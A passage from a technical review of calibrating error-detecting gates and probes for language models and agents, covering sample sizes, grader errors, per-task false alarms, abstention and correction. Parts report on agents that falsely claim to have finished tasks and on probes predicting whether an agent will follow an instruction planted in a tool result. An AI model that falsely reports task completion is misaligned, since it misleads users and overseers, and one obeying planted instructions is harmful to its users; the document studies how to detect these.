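An operator may also want to limit the share of correct answers that the gate flags. Gao derives how many examples this takes. The calculation uses only correct answers, since only they can cause false alarms.

Suppose the insurer has error scores for M independent right answers and sets the threshold at the highest of them, so that the gate flags only answers that score higher still. This is the strictest limit on flagging that the data can support. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if all M scores fell outside the top 5% of scores for right answers. Each score does so with probability 0.95, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95^M. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05:

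0.95^M ≤ 0.05, which gives M ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4.

The insurer therefore needs at least 59 right answers. With 58, the chance of a mistake is 5.1%. A 10% limit on false alarms requires 29 right answers, and a 1% limit requires 299. By the same arithmetic, Learn then Test needs at least 59 released answers, all of them right, to certify a 5% selective risk.

With exactly 59 examples, the threshold must be set at the highest score, so one right answer with an unusually high score could raise it so much that the gate catches few errors. Setting the threshold at the second-highest score requires 93 examples, and setting it at the third-highest requires 124. None of these sample sizes guarantees any particular detection rate.

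The examples also have to be independent, so 59 versions of the same customer question would not be enough. In one of Gao's experiments, on an agent that carries out tasks in business software, a probe had an AUROC of 0.874 but only 23 independent calibration cases without a violation. That was too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate, since 0.9^23 is 8.9%, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. A rule that never raised an alarm would have had a false-alarm rate of zero, but it would have caught no violations.

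### When the grader is wrong

All of these guarantees apply to errors as the calibration labels define them. If the grader accepts wrong answers, the certified error rate will be too low, and more data from the same grader will not correct it. If the insurer's grader finds eight errors among 300 released answers but overlooks another six, the true count is 14, well above the limit.

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query. The usual way to grade a query is to run it on one database and check whether it returns the same result as a reference query. This is lenient, because two queries with different meanings can return the same table. A stricter method runs both queries on a collection of databases built to expose such differences.

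The researchers tested four models on 508 questions, sampling 50 queries for each question. They grouped the queries by result, answered with the largest group, and used its share of the samples as the confidence score. They then applied conformal risk control with a 10% target, using labels from the single database. On the same kind of labels, the share of questions with a wrong answer stayed close to 10%. Under the stricter method, it was 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the data split.

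The stricter method wasn't reliable either. Two SQL experts judged the answers of two of the models without seeing how either method had graded them:

| Model | Single database | Many databases | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-AutoSQL 32B | 9.8% | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| XiYanSQL 32B | 9.8% | 13.0% | 20.0% |

The two automatic columns are averages over three runs, while the experts judged only one run, so small differences mean little. But in both cases the true rate was close to twice the target. The experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers the stricter method had accepted, and only about 37% of those it had rejected.

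Many of the disagreements came from errors in the benchmark. For example, one question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for the name in lower case and finds nothing, so a model that returns the right number is marked wrong. The researchers estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a faulty reference query.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with five other confidence scores, including two based only on token probabilities, and the gap between the two grading methods remained similar. They did not test a probe. An operator can check for grading errors by having people regrade a random sample of the released answers.

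### Guarantees for each group of users

A gate can meet its overall target while making far more errors for some users than for others. If the insurer's gate releases eight wrong answers out of 300, all eight could be about travel claims.

Salem and colleagues tested a single global threshold on multiple-choice questions grouped by subject and difficulty. When the mix of groups changed moderately after calibration, the error rate exceeded the target in up to 47% of trials. They instead propose a separate threshold for each group, set using the Clopper–Pearson bound. The system first checks a question's score against the threshold for its most specific group. If that group has no certified threshold, or the score fails it, the system tries the next broader group. It abstains if the score passes no group's threshold.

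Certifying several groups at once requires more data. With ten groups and a Bonferroni correction, each test may wrongly certify its group at most 0.5% of the time. To certify a 5% error rate, each group needs at least 104 released answers with no errors, instead of 59. Groups too small to certify have to use a broader group's threshold.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the method had no violations in 500 resampled trials for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, but coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a global threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the gate either abstained on every question or, for Llama, let one group slightly exceed the target.

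The formal guarantee is also weaker than it appears. The correction accounts for the number of groups but not for the 100 thresholds that the method tries within each group before choosing the most lenient one that passes. The main results come from a version that also uses the same calibration data to set the thresholds at every level. Another version splits the data between levels, which removes that dependence but leaves fewer examples for each group.

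### A certified probe on new tasks

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, by Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), applies Learn then Test to a probe on the hidden states of models that control robots. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The probe is a small recurrent network that estimates at each step whether the robot is about to fail at its task.

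The researchers certified two rates together, with 90% confidence. The false-alarm rate had to stay below one target, and the share of failures detected before they happened had to stay above another. Guarantees on both rates also give a lower bound on precision:

precision ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α),

where π is the share of attempts that fail, β is the guaranteed detection rate and α is the limit on false alarms. If the insurer could guarantee its gate's detection and false-alarm rates, the 57% precision calculated earlier would become a guaranteed minimum, as long as at least 10% of answers were wrong.

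The probe was calibrated in 14 runs on simulated tasks, with false-alarm targets between 10% and 50%. At targets of 15% and above, Learn then Test certified no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. In the runs where it certified one, both rates met their targets on new attempts at tasks the probe had seen in training. A simpler conformal method always returned a threshold, but its false-alarm rate met the target in only 57% to 71% of runs.

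The guarantee doesn't extend to unfamiliar tasks, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration data. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm rate met its target in 40% to 86% of certified runs, and the detection rate met its target in 57% to 90%. The simpler method met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of runs. Part of this difference may come from excluding the runs that Learn then Test did not certify, which were probably harder. The percentages are rough, because most targets had only 7 to 10 certified runs.

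## False alarms in long answers and agent tasks

The gates described so far make one decision per question. Suppose the insurer replaces its assistant with an agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. To settle a claim, the agent might look up the policy, read the repair invoice, calculate the payment and send it. A probe scores every step, and an alarm at any step stops the task and sends it to a claims handler.

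The alarm unit is the piece of work on which one alarm leads to one intervention. Here that is the whole task, so the insurer can't tell from a per-step false-alarm rate how often the gate will interrupt a task that was going well.

A long answer can mix right and wrong claims, so *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains linear probes to label individual tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes detected made-up entities with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. How these figures apply to a gate depends on what an alarm does. If the gate underlines doubtful claims for the reader, false alarms should be counted per claim. If it withholds the whole answer, they should be counted per answer, because a correct answer with 20 claims has 20 chances to be withheld by mistake.

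### How false alarms add up

Let f be the false-alarm rate of each check, and let n be the number of checks in a task that the agent completes correctly. If the checks are independent, the chance that none of them raises an alarm is (1 − f)^n. The false-alarm rate for the whole task is therefore

F = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

With a 5% false-alarm rate per check, this gives:

| Checks per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
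|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate per task | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

The insurer would need a false-alarm rate of 0.51% per step to keep the rate for a ten-step task at 5%. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, a probe that catches 60% of wrong steps at a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only about 25% of them at 0.51%.

Steps in the same task share much of their text, so their scores are unlikely to be independent. Gao gives bounds that hold for any kind of dependence:

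f ≤ F ≤ min(1, nf).

If each of n steps has a false-alarm rate of f, the rate per task is between f and nf. It can't be lower than f, because an alarm at any one step stops the task. It can't be higher than nf, because adding up the rates for all the steps counts every stopped task at least once. The rate is f when the same tasks set off every check, and nf when no task sets off more than one. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two checks that each let through 98% of successful runs. Together they let through 98% if they stop the same runs, and 96% if they stop different ones.

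If each of ten steps has a 5% false alarm rate, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how often the alarms occur in the same tasks. More data on individual steps won't narrow this range, because the rate per step is 5% in every case. To find the rate per task, the insurer has to count the tasks that have false alarms.

### Calibrating on the highest score

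An alarm goes off during a task exactly when the task's highest score crosses the threshold. The insurer can therefore treat the highest score as the task's only score and choose the threshold accordingly. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the agent on calibration tasks and keep the ones it completes correctly.
2. Record the highest step score in each of these tasks.
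3. Sort these maximum scores and set the threshold so that few enough of them exceed it.

With 200 successful tasks and a 5% limit on false alarms, the insurer could set the threshold at the tenth-highest of these scores if it wanted the limit to hold on average. To be 95% confident that the particular threshold it uses meets the limit, it would need the fifth-highest. The steps within a task can depend on each other in any way, because each task contributes only one score. The minimum of 59 examples from the previous section now means 59 tasks, so 59 steps from six tasks would not be enough.

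When Sadhuka and colleagues calibrated the score at each step with isotonic regression, the false-alarm rate per task could still exceed the limit.

The method based on maximum scores has worked fairly well in tests. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) applied one threshold to every step of a model's solutions to maths problems, using scores from a separate 7-billion-parameter grader. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits, and the monitor typically flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. Replacing the grader with the model's own token probabilities kept false alarms under control but weakened detection, which fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of around 30%.

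In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on agents, using a small recurrent network that reads the text record of each step. They set a 10% limit on false alarms per successful run. The actual rate was 7.2% to 9.1% on WebArena, where agents use websites, and 10.8% to 13.1% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. The guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, and the τ²-Bench results probably all used the same set, so one unlucky set may explain why they exceeded the limit.

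Detection rates also don't measure how much time a warning leaves. On τ²-Bench, a version trained to predict failure within three steps caught 99.7% of failed runs, with an average of 17% of the run remaining. A version trained to predict failure at any later point caught 88%, but with 55% remaining.

A single threshold on the highest score can also miss many failures, because one odd score in a long successful task is enough to push the threshold up. Sadhuka and colleagues propose using the whole history of scores instead. At each step t, their method estimates

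M_t = p(s₁, …, s_t | failure) / p(s₁, …, s_t | success),

the ratio of how likely the scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one. They then calibrate on the highest value of M_t in each successful run. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require several steps, they compared three rules with a 40% limit on false alarms:

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
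| Uncalibrated scores | 60% | 84% |
| Threshold on the highest score | 12% | 36% |
| Threshold on the highest ratio | 31% | 78% |

The ratio's advantage may not hold generally. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on maths problems, a plain threshold did about as well as the version of this method that stayed within its limit, and raised alarms earlier.

A system can also use a different threshold at each step. Ruan and colleagues did this with linear probes on the hidden states of three small models, which played a crafting game or shopped on a simulated website. The system could abort a run after any of the first six rounds. An early abort saves more computation, but the probes' accuracy was sometimes close to chance in the first round or two. The researchers therefore searched 46,656 ways of dividing the permitted false alarms among the six rounds and chose the one that saved the most tokens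 on a validation set.

This saved 25% to 60% of tokens, depending on the model and environment, when the target was to keep 90% of successful runs. The best single checkpoint saved 3% to 40%, and equally strict limits at every round saved at most 8%. The share of successful runs kept was within 2.4 percentage points of the target on average. However, searching over so many options gives no formal guarantee, so an operator who needs one has to test the chosen thresholds on new data.

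### When errors are rare

Even with the right alarm unit, precision will be low if the agent rarely fails, as it was for the insurer's more accurate model. Suppose the insurer's agent fails on 2% of 10,000 tasks, and its gate has a 70% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The gate catches 140 of the 200 failures but also stops 490 of the 9,800 successful tasks, so only 22% of its alarms are correct. To raise that to half without catching fewer failures, the insurer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 1.4%.

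The result is much worse if the 5% false-alarm rate applies to each step. With ten independent steps per task, the gate would stop about 3,930 successful tasks, and fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct even if it caught every failure.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false successes", a kind of failure for which alarms are especially useful. In a false success, an agent reports that it has completed a task when it hasn't, for example by telling a customer that a refund is on its way when the database has no record of one. Of 9,876 runs on τ²-Bench by eight families of models, 1,730 failed, and about 36% of those failures were false successes. The share was 45% to 48% for airline and retail tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated user could also check whether the problem was fixed.

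Advani trained a classifier to tell false successes from real ones. It uses weighted counts of words and word pairs in the text, not activations. The table compares this classifier with the best of several language models prompted to judge whether the agent had finished. The flag rate is the share of all runs sent for review.

| Flag rate | Classifier: detection | Classifier: precision | Judge: detection | Judge: precision |
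|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

Advani concludes that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the judge for the same review effort, but the two were compared on runs with very different rates of false success. The rate was about 7% in the classifier's runs and nearly half in the judge's. Flagging 10% of the judge's runs could therefore have caught at most about 21% of the false successes, even with a perfect ranking. The classifier still looks much better. Half of its flags were correct, compared with about 7% if runs were flagged at random, while 58% of the judge's flags were correct, which is only slightly better than random flagging.

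At the 10% flag rate, the classifier's false-alarm rate is about 5%, so it performs much like the gate in the insurer example. If false successes made up only 2% of runs, its precision would fall from 50% to about 21%. The test also excluded runs in which the agent admitted failure, and a deployed classifier would have to handle those runs too.

The classifier depends heavily on vocabulary. Its AUROC was about 0.83 on new tasks of the same kinds, but similar classifiers scored below 0.70 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. On AppWorld, where agents use personal apps, a classifier that used only the sequence of software calls reached 0.95, but its task was easier because it compared false successes with failures that the agent had reported. Advani did not test a probe on hidden states.

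### Four probes at fixed false-alarm limits

Gao tested how well probes with good AUROCs work as alarms in four settings. The probes predict task failure in only one, ST-WebAgentBench. In the others, they predict properties of the input or other kinds of behaviour, so those results show how thresholds behave but not how well a probe detects errors.

In each setting, Gao trained the probe on one set of data and chose thresholds on another, using the highest score in each alarm unit. The thresholds had to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. Gao then applied them unchanged to the test data and counted alarms by unit. Gao's preset target was to detect at least 80% of positive cases at both false-alarm limits.

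| Setting | What the probe predicts | Calibration cases | AUROC | Detection at 5% limit | Detection at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | The user's input is high-stakes | 69 | 0.945 | 50% | 65% |
| LASR | The model will refuse the request | 372 | 0.934 | 72% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | The agent will follow a planted instruction | 100 | 0.803 | 5% | 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | The agent will fail at its task | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

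The calibration cases are the ones in which an alarm would be false. No probe reached 80% detection at either limit, not even the two with AUROCs above 0.93.

Models Under Pressure missed detections partly because its calibration set was small. With 69 cases, the 5% threshold had to be the highest score among them, and the actual false-alarm rate was only 1%. A larger set might have allowed a lower threshold. LASR had enough cases, so its missed detections at the 5% limit came mostly from overlap between the two groups' scores.

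Adding the activation probe to a text-based monitor still raised detection at the 5% limit, from 38% to 64% for Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% for LASR.

The AgentDojo results were worse. In each case, an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B read a tool result containing a planted instruction, and the probe predicted whether the agent would carry it out. Gao treated the agent's ten attempts at each case as one alarm unit, as if a system might retry the task. A flag on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for that case, and a flag on any unsafe attempt counted as a detection. Of the 82 test cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

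A second probe, which used the average hidden state over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. It caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit and four at the 10% limit. The AUROC compares single attempts, but detections are counted per case, and the threshold has to be high enough that most cases have no safe attempt above it.

The choice of unit matters for text-based monitors too. With one attempt per case and a 5% limit, AgentDojo's text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases. With ten attempts and a new threshold, it caught 2 of 38. The mix of cases also changed, so not all of the difference comes from the extra attempts.

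At the 10% limit, the false alarm rate on AgentDojo was well above what was expected from calibration. The main probe flagged 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%), and a monitor combining the probe with text flagged 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets involved different user tasks, which may explain the mismatch.

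ST-WebAgentBench, the business-software test from the previous section, had only 23 calibration cases, too few to set a threshold. The audit therefore gives no detection rate for the one setting that predicts errors.

Gao also found that a probe with a lower AUROC can make a better alarm. Training the LASR probe to rank requests well only at low false-alarm rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This test was exploratory and used data that Gao had already examined. A version trained for the 5% limit lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

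The study has several other limits:

- Gao had seen earlier results for Models Under Pressure and LASR before designing the analysis. In LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, although removing them changed detection by less than 2 percentage points.
- AgentDojo fell two short of the 40 unsafe cases that Gao had required in advance, and it covered only one type of attack.
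- Both agent settings used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model.
- Gao did not measure the cost of reviews or whether acting on alarms improved results, and the four settings are not a random sample of possible uses.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

AUROC can also mislead when a test includes many different tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. If every attempt at the first task gets an error score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second gets 0.9, the AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. Within either task it is 0.5, because all ten attempts have the same score.

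In the researchers' main datasets, more than 99.9% of the pairs of runs used to calculate AUROC come from different tasks or different agents. On one set of programming runs, a score based only on how often the same agent failed its other attempts at a task had an AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that read the agent's first five turns had an AUROC of 0.69 over all runs but only 0.54 within tasks. After 20 turns, its within-task AUROC rose to 0.65. In another dataset, the within-task AUROC stayed near 0.5 throughout.

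Linear probes on hidden states were also close to guessing early in a run. For one of the models, the test could reliably detect only an AUROC above about 0.55, so it could have missed a small early signal. Ruan and colleagues found much stronger early signals, with AUROCs of up to 0.86 in the first round, but they compared runs across tasks. They tested their probes on tasks absent from the training data, so the probes could not have memorised those tasks, but they may still have detected that a new task looked hard.

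Whether this matters depends on what the alarm does. If the insurer's gate sends a claim to a person, a probe that detects hard claims is useful even if it can't predict which attempts at them will fail. But if the gate restarts the agent on the same claim, the probe has to detect that the current attempt is going worse than another would.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a fixed token budget and found that choosing which tasks received tokens led to more solved tasks than stopping runs early. Early stopping helped only when a monitor's AUROC within tasks reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, and the early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

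## Abstaining, correcting, or deferring to a stronger model

A system can respond to a flagged answer without involving a person by withholding the answer, making it vaguer, asking for missing information, correcting it, or deferring the question to a stronger model. If the flagged answer was right, withholding it only deprives the user of it, while correcting it or deferring the question may replace it with a wrong one.

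### Withholding the riskiest answers

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* measures how much a probe improves abstention on synthetic logic questions. Each question gave some facts and rules, and the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The test compared two ways of choosing which of 614 answers to withhold. One used only surface features, such as the length of the reasoning and its token probabilities. The other also used hidden states from the prompt and the reasoning, up to the line that gives the final answer.

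At 70% coverage, 88.4% of released answers were right with surface features alone, and 92.6% were right with hidden states added. About 430 answers were released at that coverage, so adding hidden states reduced the number of wrong ones from about 50 to 32. At 95% coverage, the difference was within noise.

The probe was often checking an answer that the model had already given. An audit of some of the data found that 56% of answers stated the correct conclusion before the final line. This is not a problem for a gate that can wait for the reasoning to finish, but a system that can wait might also sample several answers and compare them. The paper tested the early probe described above, which reads only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, against this alternative. The probe added no measurable benefit to a baseline that used the agreement among four finished answers, their length and confidence,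 and some features of the question. The early probe's remaining advantage is that it can be used to stop a doubtful answer before it is finished.

Probes have also improved abstention for models that read text in images and videos, where mistaking a 50 mph speed limit for 60 could cause an accident. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on each layer's hidden states, kept the five best, and used their votes to decide whether to abstain. Averaged over four benchmarks, abstention accuracy (the share of decisions that release a right answer or withhold a wrong one) was 7.6% higher than with the best alternative.

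### Training the model to abstain

An operator could instead fine-tune the model to abstain on its own. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with gates on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. One of the training methods, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

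A model trained this way has a fixed coverage, so the researchers adjusted each gate's threshold to match it. They then divided selective risk into parts:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate without abstention, and c is coverage. G_ans is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

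A gate doesn't change the answers, so its G_ans is zero and its G_dis is its precision. For the insurer, the formula gives 0.10/0.895 − (0.105/0.895) × 0.571, which is the 4.5% calculated earlier. If training also corrected 100 more answers than it made wrong, and the gate's coverage and G_dis stayed the same, selective risk would fall to 3.4%.

TruthRL was no better than a gate based on semantic entropy at choosing which questions to withhold. On average, the original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions TruthRL withheld, compared with 84.6% of those withheld by the semantic entropy gate and 59.5% of those withheld by a gate based on token probability. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, which lowered selective risk by about 5 percentage points.

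Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly and then added a gate, fitting a new probe to each trained model. The table gives average selective risk. Coverage is the same within each row but differs between rows.

| Abstention training method | Model trained to abstain | Original model with probe gate | Accuracy-trained model with probe gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
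| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The gate's lead over TruthRL is small and depends on the model. Averaged over three versions of TruthRL, the lead was about 5 points for Qwen3 8B, while TruthRL was 0.3 points ahead on the other two models. The gate's clearer advantage is control over coverage. Varying TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Each change also required another training run, whereas a gate needs only a new threshold.

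Training for accuracy sometimes made the model's output confidence a worse predictor of its errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROCs of token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often fell substantially, while the refitted probe's AUROC changed much less. Even the best of these systems was wrong, on average, on more than a fifth of the questions it answered, so most uses would need a better model or much lower coverage.

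### Withholding when the context lacks the answer

Many assistants answer from a document supplied with the question, and they may answer confidently even if the document doesn't contain the answer. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, built a gate that scores a hidden state and has the system abstain when the score is low. Like the probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the gate scores the state along the difference between two average hidden states, one for contexts that contain the answer and one for contexts that don't. It detects only missing evidence, so it can't detect when the model has misread a document that does contain the answer.

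The system also includes a small network meant to improve the answers, which adds a vector to the hidden states at three middle layers. (The paper calls this network a "probe", although it edits activations.) The edit disturbs the state that the gate reads. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it lowered the gate's AUROC on one dataset from 0.919 to 0.836. The researchers trained another network to reconstruct the original hidden state from the edited one, which required no labels and raised the AUROC to 0.888. The system can then answer and decide whether to abstain in a single pass.

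The final test used four datasets of 2,000 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text. A response counted as correct if it gave the right answer or abstained on an unanswerable question.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 1.5B alone | Qwen2.5 1.5B with the full system | Qwen2.5 7B alone | Qwen2.5 7B with the full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 59.1% | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.5% |
| RepLiQA | 43.9% | 78.8% | 62.2% | 84.9% |
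| MuSiQue, curated | 56.0% | 65.4% | 62.5% | 72.1% |
| MuSiQue, full | 41.0% | 42.3% | 50.8% | 50.4% |

A system that always abstained would score 50%, so neither model performs usefully on the full version of MuSiQue. On the other datasets, the gate helps a lot. The answer-improving network learned only from answerable questions, which largely stopped the models from abstaining on their own. Adding the gate raised the score by at least 23 percentage points in every test. Each result comes from fitting and testing within a single dataset, with labelled examples used to choose the layer.

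### Giving less detail or asking a question

Abstaining from a long answer because of one doubtful detail wastes the rest of it. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose making the doubtful details vaguer:

1. The model writes an answer, splits it into separate claims and gives a confidence score for each.
2. For each claim below the threshold, the model writes a series of less and less specific versions and scores those too.
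3. The system keeps the most specific version that passes, or drops the claim if none does.
4. The model combines the remaining claims into a new answer.

For example, the insurer's assistant might replace "We will pay you $2,340 on 9 June" with "We will pay you in June".

Goren and colleagues measured coverage as the share of information that remained. A claim contains more information the more possibilities it rules out, so saying that someone was born in London counts for more than saying they were born in England. They measured risk as the share of claims that a fact-checking model could not support from Wikipedia. Across five models and two benchmarks, making claims vaguer consistently gave a better trade-off than deleting them, improving the area under the risk–coverage curve by up to 35.6%.

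In this study, the model stated its own confidence scores. Scores from a probe could replace them, but the probe would have to score every rewritten version, and its training data would need to include vague claims. Vague answers also have limited value when the user needs the specific detail, as when a customer asks for a deadline and learns only that there is one.

If the answer depends on a missing fact, such as which policy the customer holds, the assistant can ask for it. A gate that detects insufficient context, like the one in *You Only Pass Once*, could trigger the request.

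In *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026), a model working on maths problems paused during its reasoning to ask a "teacher" a question. The teacher was usually a copy of the same model with no extra information. At each check, the system sampled several possible questions, and a probe used the hidden states before and after each one to estimate the chance that the final answer would be right. If any estimate was 60% or lower, the system sent the highest-scoring question to the teacher, and the model used the reply to rewrite the current step.

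The probe's estimates were fairly accurate, with Brier scores of 0.12 to 0.16 before the teacher replied. However, the interventions were as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to fix a wrong one. On competition maths, accuracy went from 86.6% to 85.6% for Qwen3 4B and from 88.5% to 89.1% for Qwen3 14B, both without extended reasoning. Olmo 3 7B was an exception, improving from 91.2% to 97.0% while using about 50% more tokens. These results provide little evidence about asking users, who can supply facts that the teacher didn't have.

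Any action that replaces answers can spoil some of them. Let q be the gate's precision, f the share of flagged wrong answers that the action fixes, and b the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. The action raises accuracy only if

qf > (1 − q)b, which gives q > b / (f + b).

Suppose that rewriting an answer fixes 30% of wrong ones and spoils 10% of right ones. Rewriting flagged answers then helps only if more than 25% of them are wrong. The insurer's original gate has a precision of 57%, so each day rewriting would fix 180 answers and spoil 45. With the more accurate model from the first section, precision is only 20%, and rewriting would fix 36 and spoil 49.

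### Correcting individual claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) present a system that finds and repairs false claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B. One of its four probes locates each claim by predicting whether each token belongs to the same claim as the one before. Another estimates the chance that the claim is false. If that estimate exceeds 70%, the system prompts the model, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct the claim.

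The other two probes score the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. A good retraction identifies the false claim and admits uncertainty, while a good correction also supplies a true and specific replacement. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the labels for all four probes, using web search to check facts.

The researchers used the last two probes as a reward to train Gemma to make better repairs. The trained model generates 32 attempts for each flagged claim. A majority vote decides which action to take, and the matching probe picks the best attempt. The system can then insert that repair before the answer is finished, so that it is in the model's context when the model writes the rest.

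Altogether, this reduced hallucinations by 58%. The table shows where the reduction came from, starting from 100 false claims by the original model.

| Source of the reduction | False claims removed | False claims left |
|---|---|---|
| Training made the model less prone to false claims | 10 | 90 |
| Inserted repairs made the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 | 55 |
| Repairs resolved the flagged claims, after subtracting any harm | 13 | 42 |

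Most of the reduction therefore comes from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. It seems to have become more cautious once its own mistakes were pointed out in the text. This effect doesn't depend on the training. With the same monitoring and inserted repairs, the original Gemma had about 31% fewer hallucinations, roughly the same reduction as the trained model achieved without insertion. Some of the caution was a matter of saying less, since answers with inserted repairs averaged 59 claims instead of 64.

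Direct repairs contributed less because the system missed many false claims and failed to resolve many of those it found. The probe that judges claims had an AUROC of 0.94 when Gemini had already marked where each claim began and ended. In use, the system had to locate the claims itself, and it caught 56% of the false ones, with a precision of 85%. The model corrected 22% of the false claims caught, retracted 36% and failed to resolve 42%. Out of every 100 false claims, about 12 were corrected, 20 were retracted, 24 were caught but unresolved, and 44 were missed. A retraction counts as a success here, although the user doesn't learn the right answer.

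At these rates, repairs would resolve about 18 of the 55 false claims in the table's second row, but the net reduction was 13. The difference probably comes from new errors, such as true claims that the model wrongly "corrected".

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The probes were also better than Gemma at judging repairs. When the system chose among 256 attempts for each claim, selecting by probe score resolved nearly 15 percentage points more claims than selecting by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10.

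Gemini graded the final results with much the same prompts and tools that had produced the training labels, so its mistakes could affect both, although the researchers also checked samples by hand. Repeated insertions occasionally made the rest of an answer degenerate. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed; the largest drop was 2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

In this system, the probes detect errors and evaluate the repairs that the model writes. Using a probe's direction to shift the hidden states towards correct answers has been less successful. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested seven ways of choosing a direction, and none consistently improved the model's answers.

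A simpler form of correction is to sample several answers and return the one with the lowest error score. The same paper tested this on 39 logic questions where the model's four answers included both right and wrong ones. A probe picked a right answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only surface features did so 35 times, largely by avoiding answers in which the model never reached a clear conclusion. In a test where all four answers were complete, the probe picked a right answer on 27 of 32 questions and the surface-feature selector on 24, but this difference is too small to be conclusive.

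### When a stronger model helps

Deferring a question is useful only if the small model would get it wrong and the large model would get it right. An error predictor for the small model estimates only the first of these. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, studied the difference with Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 12B on 250 maths problems from GSM8K. Their reported accuracies imply these counts:

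| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 71 | 22 |
| Small model wrong | 50 | 107 |

Pishehvar and colleagues used semantic entropy, calculated from ten of a small model's answers, to decide which problems to defer to a large model. The small model got 157 problems wrong, but deferring would have fixed only 50 of them. Semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but predicted which problems would benefit from deferral with an AUROC of 0.734. The small model's answers disagree when a problem is hard for it, whether or not the large model could solve it.

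This also explains why deferring helps least on the hardest questions. Both models answer easy questions correctly and fail on the hardest ones, so most of the benefit comes from questions in between. A router that starts with the highest error scores may first defer the questions that neither model can answer. In a small pilot on PopQA, which asks about little-known facts, both models were wrong on 72% of questions. The researchers concluded that looking up the facts would help more than using a larger model.

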